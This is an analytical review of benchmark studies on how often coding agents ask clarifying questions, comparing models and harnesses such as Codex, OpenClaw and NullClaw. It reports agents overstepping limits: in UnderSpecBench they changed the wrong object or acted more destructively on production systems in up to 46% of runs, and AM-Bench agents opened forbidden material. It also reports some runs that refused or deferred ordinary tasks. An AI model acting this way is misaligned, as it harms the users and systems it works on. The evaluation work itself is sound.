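*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the university group behind CLARITI, varied how strongly it encouraged the agent to ask questions. GPT-4o reduced each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified to a short summary. The agent ran in OpenHands and had no ask tool, but it could ask in plain messages, which a second copy of GPT-4o answered with access to the full report. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are now several generations old.

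In the first experiment, the researchers told the agent that they were holding back helpful details and that it must begin by asking for them. Answers improved the repair rate by up to 74% over runs without questions. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the repair rate it had when given full reports. The figure was up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen 3 Coder often skipped the questions until the researchers added a phase in which it could write only questions.

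These results show how much answers help but not whether an agent would have asked, because the agents had to ask. They may also overstate the benefit, since the simulated user knew which files needed changing and the prompt omitted this even in the runs with full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 repaired about 60% of the bugs when it had obtained the file names and 38% when it hadn't.

The second experiment made asking optional. Each agent received either a full report or a summary, with one of three instructions. The neutral one told it to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise to go ahead. The moderate one told it to check the information carefully and skip questions only when "absolutely sure". The strong one told it that success depended on having every relevant detail and that even minor ambiguities mattered. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted questions in the first three turns only and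 published error rates. Converted into the share of runs in which the agent asked, on summaries and then on full reports, they are:

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
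| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Comparing the rates for summaries and full reports helps separate judgement from compliance. If stronger wording only makes a model more obedient, it will ask more often about both. Llama 3.1 did that, and its two rates were never more than four points apart. The moderate instruction raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's rate from 19% to 91% on summaries, the largest jump in the table, but also from 0% to 24% on full reports. Only Claude Sonnet 4, given the strong instruction, asked much more often about summaries, which leave out information, and less often about full reports. DeepSeek-v2 asked less often as the encouragement grew, which is hard to explain.

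On summaries alone, Llama 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 would have tied at 91% under the moderate instruction. Pu and colleagues used almost only incomplete tasks, so a similar difference could exist without showing up in their shares.

The summaries also leave out code and error messages more thoroughly than real vague bug reports do, so an agent could recognise them largely by their length and style. A request like the manager's, which seems complete until the agent opens the folder, is a harder test.

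### A second agent to look for gaps

A developer can also give the job of detecting missing information to a separate agent, instead of adding a sentence to the original agent's prompt. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?*, using OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. One agent explored and edited the code while another checked whether information was missing. The pair repaired 69.4% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for a single agent doing both jobs.

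*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the June revision of the study, gives two reference repair rates for Sonnet 4.5, 54.8% with no interaction and 70.4% with fully specified reports. The single agent therefore recovered 6.4 of the 15.6 points lost to missing information, and the pair recovered 14.6.

The post also reports how often the pair asked, which was on 68.8% of tasks, with about three questions each time. Over 500 tasks, the percentages correspond to these counts:

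| Tasks | Number | Repaired with no interaction | Repaired by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair asked | 344 | 153 | 227 |
| The pair didn't ask | 156 | 121 | 120 |

The pair almost never lost anything by not asking. Sonnet alone repaired 44% of the tasks the pair asked about and 78% of the tasks it didn't. This is better evidence of judgement than a high clarification rate. But all the tasks were underspecified, so the results don't show how often the pair would ask about fully specified tasks.

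With Kimi K2.6, the same arrangement also repaired 69.4%, but it asked the user questions on 87% of tasks, nearly nine each time. A developer answering them would quickly notice this difference between the two models, which the repair rates don't show.

The second agent has probably helped less with newer models on shorter work. *CONTRA*, the October 2026 study of which questions a coding agent should ask, compared a plain prompt with the second-agent design on the short programming tasks of ClarifyCodeBench. On average across GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini, adding the second agent raised the share of needed questions that the model asked from 19.3% to 23.6%, but lowered precision, the share of its questions that were needed, from 41.6% to 33.0%. With GPT-5.5, precision fell from 59.3% to 34.3%. Such tasks leave little work in progress for a second agent to inspect, which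 may be why it added so little.

A more elaborate procedure, CONTRA, did better with the same models. It has the model propose many questions, each with two plausible answers, and write three programs for each answer. It then runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two answers lead to reliably different outputs. In the sales task, a program that ignores returns reports 500 for North and one that deducts them when they came back reports 440, so CONTRA keeps the question about returns. It would drop a question about a variable's name, because the answer wouldn't change the output. GPT-5.5 asked 15.1% of the needed questions with a plain prompt and 36.7% with CONTRA, while its precision fell only from 59.3% to 50.2%. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so even a clarification score that accounts for question quality depends heavily on the software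 around the model.

### The same hint, a much lower rate

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reused LHAW's tasks to study timing in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. In their main experiment, the agent had no ask tool. Instead, the harness supplied the missing information at a chosen point in the run, in a message written as if the user had remembered it. They based these points on the number of actions the model needed when it had full instructions.

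Timing mattered most when the goal was missing. On MCP-Atlas, agents passed 40% of such tasks without the information. They passed 78% when it arrived 10% of the way through the run, 50% when it arrived at 30%, and 39% when it arrived at 70%, about the same as without it. When the missing item was a data source, the pass rate fell more gently, from 46% for an early message to 25% for a very late one, below the 33% they passed without it. These samples are small, with 18 and 28 model-task pairs. Even so, a clarification rate that counts late questions the same as early ones will hide much of this effect.

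In a separate set of 300 sessions, they turned the ask tool back on to see what models would do unprompted, although "unprompted" is generous. The prompt included the same three sentences that Pu and colleagues had used, including the one about missing critical information. Both studies used tasks from TheAgentCompany and three of the same models:

| Model | Asked, Pu and colleagues | Asked, Gulati and colleagues |
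|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 0% |

The two studies rank the models in the same order, but their rates differ by 32 to 56 points. Part of the gap may come from the way Pu and colleagues counted, yet even the 73% in their comparison of planning styles is well above 52%. The later study used seven base tasks instead of 13. It also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, so a model repeats itself almost exactly on the same task. A hundred sessions on seven tasks then contain far fewer than a hundred independent observations, and Sonnet's 23 sessions with a question could come from as few as two tasks.

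Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much because it asked in 52% of sessions. That is doubtful because the researchers had removed something from every task. GPT-5.2 did succeed less often than Sonnet, in 3% of sessions compared with 11%, but the two models may differ in much besides their questions. Both asked late, with the first question coming on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Sonnet, when an answer about the goal would have helped little.

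### Compliance, judgement and the tool's own description

A prompt that mentions missing information raises the rate partly because it gives the model a reason to look for gaps and partly because the model treats it as an instruction to ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an extreme case of the second effect. Before each action, the agent has to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, and it must ask if the rating reaches a threshold. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they didn't state, which fits the example of the manager and the returns quite well. At that rating, the sales agent has to ask if the threshold is 0.4 but goes ahead if it is 0.6. The developer therefore sets the clarification rate by choosing the threshold, and the model determines only how tasks rank from clear to unclear.

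An ask tool is also a hint to ask questions, even if the rest of the prompt never mentions them. In the study of timing, the description of `ask_user` includes "Use this when the task is ambiguous or you need specific details". Listing the tool with this description gives the model a way to reach the user, implies that someone is there to answer, and names ambiguity as a reason to ask. An experiment that adds the tool therefore changes all three. These changes don't guarantee good questions, as the HiL-Bench results showed.

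The studies leave one combination untested:

| | Prompt doesn't mention gaps or asking | Prompt mentions gaps or asking |
|---|---|---|
| No ask tool | Wen and colleagues: asked in 0.2% to 18.1% of responses with everything removed | Ambig-SWE: 0% to 94% on summaries |
| Ask tool | No figure from these studies | LHAW: 0% to 97%; Gulati and colleagues: 0% to 52% |

The empty cell is close to everyday use of a product such as Claude Code, where the ask tool is available but users don't usually say that their request may be incomplete. The ranges in the other cells mix different models and tasks, so they can't show the effect of moving from one cell to another.

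None of these experiments tests both plain messages and an ask tool on the same tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show whether the tool changes how often a model asks. Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions in plain messages on 56% of the bug summaries under the neutral instruction, while Sonnet 4.5 used its ask tool in 11% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro. But the summaries had lost nearly all their detail, whereas Pu and colleagues had removed one or two items from long instructions, and a third of those gaps were benign.

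A cleaner experiment would use the same model and harness throughout, because Scale Labs' *HiL-Dynamics* treats the choice of when to ask as a property of the whole system. It would run 100 tasks, each in a complete and an incomplete version, with four ways to reach the user: plain messages, an ask tool with a bare description such as "sends text to the user and returns the reply", the same tool with the usual advice about ambiguity, and the tool with that advice plus a warning in the prompt. Running each combination three times would take 2,400 runs. Gulati and colleagues paid about $4,200 for 6,348 runs, so at the same price per run this experiment would cost roughly $1,600.

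## The same model in different harnesses

Researchers can also swap the whole harness, rather than just its prompt or ask tool. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues did this with AM-Bench, running five models in each of four harnesses on the same 48 tasks. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. The harnesses were Codex and three assistant programs, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw.

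Each task came in seven versions, one fully specified and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. With three runs of every combination, there were 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. Each run had its own container and a 300-second limit, and every harness accessed the same task tools through an MCP server.

A program graded each run for completeness and compliance, and success required both. A run was complete if the agent produced the required output through the required steps, and compliant if the agent kept to the constraints of the fully specified version, even when its own version left them out. Nobody answered questions, so a run counted as incomplete if the agent asked one and waited for a reply. GPT-5.5 marked every run whose record contained an explicit request for information or permission. Huang and colleagues checked these labels against the records but published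 no agreement figure.

### Twenty rates for five models

The table gives the share of runs in which the agent asked, averaged over the six incomplete versions. Each of the 20 cells in the middle covers 864 runs.

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% | 18.2% |
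| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 13.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Average | 10.7% | 9.5% | 26.6% | 8.5% | |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in about 409 of its 864 runs in NullClaw and in about 26 in OpenClaw. Whether an observer would describe the model as cautious or as hardly ever asking therefore depends on which harness's runs they had seen.

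Huang and colleagues measured the spread with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. It was 7.4 points across the four harness averages and 3.9 points across the five model averages, so by this measure the choice of harness mattered about twice as much as the choice of model.

That result depends almost entirely on NullClaw. When Huang and colleagues recalculated without it, the order reversed, with a spread of 0.9 points across harnesses and 2.7 across models. With only four harnesses, one unusual harness can decide the comparison, and a different selection might have led to the opposite conclusion.

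The other three harnesses are not interchangeable. Their averages are close partly because changing the harness raised some models' asking rates and lowered others'. GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 9.6% of runs in NanoBot and 19.4% in OpenClaw, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 13.4% to 3.0%. Each difference is about ten points on 864 runs, which is hard to attribute to chance, but they nearly cancel in the harness averages. The ranking of the models also changes. GPT-5.6 Sol asked most often in OpenClaw but ranked fourth in NullClaw, while DeepSeek V4 Pro asked least often in OpenClaw and most often in NullClaw.

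NullClaw's effect varied by model. The two DeepSeek models and GLM-5.3 asked roughly three to four times as often in NullClaw as they did on average in other harnesses, or more in the case of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two GPT models asked in about 10% of NullClaw runs.

Some of the extra questions had nothing to do with missing information. Agents in NullClaw asked 17.0 points more often than agents in the other three harnesses on incomplete tasks, but they also asked 6.3 points more often on fully specified tasks, where a question is normally a false alarm. Either NullClaw makes models more likely to ask questions in general, or GPT-5.5 mislabelled some NullClaw messages as requests. Subtracting the false alarms leaves an excess of about 10.7 points that appeared only when something was missing. When Huang and colleagues subtracted each model-harness pairing's rate on complete tasks from its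 rate on incomplete ones, the spread was 5.0 points across harnesses and 2.6 across models.

### Agents asked about goals and seldom about limits

The rates also varied with the kind of gap. These are averages over all 20 pairings:

| Version of the task | Asked | Completed | Compliant | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
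| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On the fully specified versions, 76.5% of runs succeeded. Agents asked the most questions when the goal was missing, as expected when a request names an input file but doesn't say what to do with it. Yet more than two thirds of those runs contained no question, and many of the agents simply stopped. GLM-5.3 in Codex left 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal unfinished but compliant, and it asked a question in 55 of them. Counting every unfinished run as a question would therefore have roughly doubled its apparent number of questions.

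Agents asked the fewest questions and got the worst results when the request was missing a constraint. In one task, the agent has to find three meeting slots for a customer review and draft an invitation. The full request forbids it to open protected profiles and validation packets. The altered request drops this ban and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is following its instructions, but it fails because the grader still applies the ban. Since the agent has no reason to think it should ask, the 4.9% is weak evidence that agents are careless about limits.

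The versions with an ambiguous constraint are a fairer test because they keep a general ban on secret material while the tool descriptions make the restricted tools sound necessary for the job. Agents had a reason to ask permission in these versions, but they asked in only 5.8% of runs and broke a constraint in more than half of all runs.

For every kind of missing information, the harness affected how often the model asked the user. When the goal was missing, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 61.8% of runs in NullClaw and 12.5% in OpenClaw. When a constraint was missing, it asked in 25.7% and 0.0% of runs, respectively.

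### What answers might have gained

Because the agents never got replies, AM-Bench can't show directly how much their questions were worth. Huang and colleagues estimate it by giving each run that asked a question the result that the same system achieved with full information. For one run, let J be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't. Let C be 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. F is the average success of the same model in the same harness over its three runs on the fully specified version of that task. Then

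estimated result = (1 − C) × J + C × F.

The estimated gain is the average of the estimated results minus the average of J.

Suppose the sales agent attempts the incomplete task three times. It succeeded in two of three runs on the fully specified task, so F is 2/3.

| Run | C | J | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about returns and stops | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Picks the first file silently | 0 | 0 | 0 |
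| Asks, picks the second file without waiting, and is right | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The agent succeeded in 33% of runs, and the estimate is (2/3 + 0 + 2/3) ÷ 3 = 44%, which is 11 points higher. The third run counts as 2/3 instead of 1 because the formula replaces its success with an average that includes a failure.

Across all the pairings, the estimate raises success on tasks with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%, above the 31.6% for tasks with an ambiguous goal. The agents asked much more often when the goal was missing, so the formula replaces more of their failures. On tasks with a missing constraint, the estimate raises success only from zero to 3.2% because few runs asked.

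It also changes the order of the harnesses:

| Harness | Runs with a question | Successful, observed | Successful, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 10.7% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| NanoBot | 9.5% | 16.2% | 23.0% |
| NullClaw | 26.6% | 19.9% | 36.0% |
| OpenClaw | 8.5% | 20.7% | 25.8% |

NullClaw goes from 2.3 points behind Codex on unattended work to an estimated 6.4 points ahead with a perfectly informed user. The order of the five models stays the same.

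The estimate assumes that the user's answer restores all the information missing from the task, even if the agent asked about only one part of it, and that the agent then performs as well as it would have with full instructions from the start. Both assumptions are generous. The estimate doesn't count the work an agent did before asking, or any violation it had already committed, such as opening a forbidden file. In the Ambig-SWE experiments, most agents that got answers still repaired fewer bugs than they did with full reports.

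NullClaw would still finish about 2 points ahead of Codex if real answers produced only half of the estimated gains, which are 16.1 points for NullClaw and 7.4 for Codex. The two would tie only if answers produced about a quarter of those gains.

More seriously, the formula ignores what the agent asked. An agent that wrote "Anything else I should know?" in every run would receive F every time, whatever the user might have replied. In NullClaw, its estimated success rate would be about 76%, the harness's average on the fully specified tasks. The estimate therefore rewards a high clarification rate by construction, and AM-Bench has no measure like HiL-Bench's precision score to detect pointless questions. Since agents in NullClaw also asked more often on fully specified tasks, some of its estimated advantage is probably undeserved.

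Runs that didn't ask a question account for most of the failures that full information could have repaired, when each failure is weighted by F. Runs that asked account for only 28.1% of these failures even in NullClaw, and 12.6% in Codex.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Replacing one harness with another changes several things at once. In AM-Bench, the tasks, task tools and 300-second limit stayed the same, but the system prompt, loop, built-in tools, permission settings and default generation settings depended on the harness. Codex ran in non-interactive mode with approvals and the sandbox switched off. NullClaw ran with memory disabled, a workspace restriction and a list of permitted Python commands. Huang and colleagues left unspecified generation settings at each harness's defaults, so the same model may have run with a different temperature or amount of reasoning in each.

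The list of settings doesn't mention an ask tool. If only some of the harnesses offered one, that could explain part of the difference.

The same time limit can affect runs differently in each harness. In NullClaw, 10.5% of runs on incomplete tasks hit the limit without finishing, compared with 0.3% in OpenClaw. An agent that explores slowly may run out of time before it would have asked a question.

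A poor match between a model and a harness can also look like a reluctance to ask. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded on only 35.4% of the fully specified tasks in OpenClaw, against 68.8% to 81.3% in the other harnesses. Those tasks left nothing to ask about, so the pairing had some other problem, which may also explain its 3.0% clarification rate.

AM-Bench compares complete harnesses, so it can show that the rate depends on the pairing of model and harness, but not which part of the harness is responsible. Judging by the effect of LHAW's notes about the user's availability, the prompt alone could produce a difference of about the size AM-Bench found. The form in which an agent acts can also matter, as it did for the two agent designs in AppWorld-UL.

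The harnesses' documentation points to some possible causes, though these are conjecture. A July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *System prompt*, close to the version that Huang and colleagues tested, describes a section named "Execution Bias", which tells the model to act on requests at once and to continue "until done or blocked". This instruction may lead a model to work around missing details, which would fit the low rates of four of the five models in OpenClaw.

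GPT-5.6 Sol is an exception, because it asked more often in OpenClaw than in any other harness. But according to the same documentation, OpenClaw gives GPT-5 models that run through its OpenAI or Codex plugins extra instructions on how to carry out work and when it counts as complete. If the test used one of those plugins, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro received different prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna would have received the same extra instructions as Sol, however, and it asked in only 5.6% of runs.

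A November copy of OpenClaw's *System prompt* also states that the prompt doesn't ask the model to "seek extra permission", because approval settings control risky actions when they run. This could lower AM-Bench's clarification rate, which includes requests for permission. The July copy has no such statement, so OpenClaw may have adopted the policy after the test.

ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates NullClaw's code repository to February 2026. According to nullclaw's *Security Overview*, the program has three levels of autonomy: read-only, "supervised" (with human oversight of medium- and high-risk actions), and full. Supervised is the default. Huang and colleagues report that they restricted NullClaw to the workspace, but they don't name the autonomy level they used. If the default applied, the harness may have told the models that a person was supervising them, or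 refused some of their actions, and either could lead a model to make a request to the user.

ZeroClaw, a similar program that AM-Bench didn't test, has a permission setting that can change the prompt in this way. According to a comment in the code published by zeroclawlabs, the prompt leaves out the "ask before acting" instructions when the setting is full autonomy. A researcher who changed that setting to avoid permission requests would also remove an instruction to ask.

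An instruction like this in NullClaw would explain why its agents also asked more often on complete tasks. It would also fit the uneven effect across models, if the DeepSeek and GLM models follow such an instruction more readily than the GPT models do. A block on risky actions explains the unevenness less well, because it should have stopped every model. These explanations could be tested by running NullClaw at each level of autonomy and by swapping its prompts with OpenClaw's while leaving the rest of each program unchanged.

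### When a guess changes a live system

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) examines tasks where a silent guess can do more damage than a wrong sales report. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

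Every task has one correct action and 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 prompts. The wordings combine three scales:

- Intent has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one.
- The target also has four, from the unique name of an object to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several.
- The reach of the action has two. It affects either a contained test environment or a shared production system, where mistakes spread and are hard to undo.

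The agents worked in containers without anyone confirming their actions. A program compared the system's state before and after each run. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did something broader or more destructive than the task needed. If the agent changed nothing, a language model read its final message and classified it as asking, refusing or deferring (only analysing, planning or reporting what it would do). A person checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 85. Cohen's kappa was 0.86 after excluding seven labels that the person found unclear.

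Ji and colleagues tested five pairings of a harness and a model, with these results in per cent of all runs:

| Harness and model | Correct and within bounds | Overstepped | Asked | Refused or deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 12.6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 7.0 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 28.2 |
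| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 18.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

In the remaining runs, 11% for DeepSeek V4 and under 4% for the others, the agent seems to have stopped without an informative message. The 55.8% to 67.8% rate of boundary crossing in the abstract counts only runs in which the agent acted. Overstepping ranged from 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs and was more common than correct action in every pairing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how current leading models would behave.

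An unclear target did the most harm. When the request named a unique object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and within bounds. When the target was most uncertain, 8.6% were, and the agent changed the wrong thing in 75.1%. Agents also asked more often as the target became less certain. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because the agent can see several candidates and so has a concrete question to ask, as the sales agent does with its three files.

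Vaguer intent had a less regular effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level, 63.1% at the third and 49.6% at the vaguest. Agents were almost as likely to act on production systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%). This agrees with AM-Bench, where agents seldom asked what they were permitted to touch. How often agents went beyond the necessary scope did vary with the kind of task. They did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on seven of the nine kinds, but in 59.8% on deployment and traffic and 77.2% on shared infrastructure.

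Two models were each run in two harnesses, which gives the most direct evidence of the harness's role. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked slightly more often in Claude Code than in OpenCode. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode (31.8% against 10.5%). The additional questions didn't make it safer, since it overstepped in about a third of runs in both harnesses. They replaced deferrals, refusals and correct completions, and correct completions fell from 25.3% in OpenCode to 15.5% in Codex.

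Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex has a proper ask tool that makes asking an obvious option. This is doubtful because OpenCode also has an ask tool, and Codex versions from the first half of 2026 generally offered theirs only in Plan mode. The difference may come from the prompts, or the model may behave differently outside Codex because OpenAI developed it for Codex.

They also conclude that the tendency to seek confirmation comes mainly from the model, and that the harness determines whether it shows. Their evidence for the first claim is that Haiku asked often in both harnesses, while DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7% of its runs. But they ran DeepSeek V4 only in OpenCode. In AM-Bench, which uses different tasks, the two DeepSeek V4 models asked in 33.0% and 47.3% of their runs in NullClaw, more than any other model did in any of the four harnesses.
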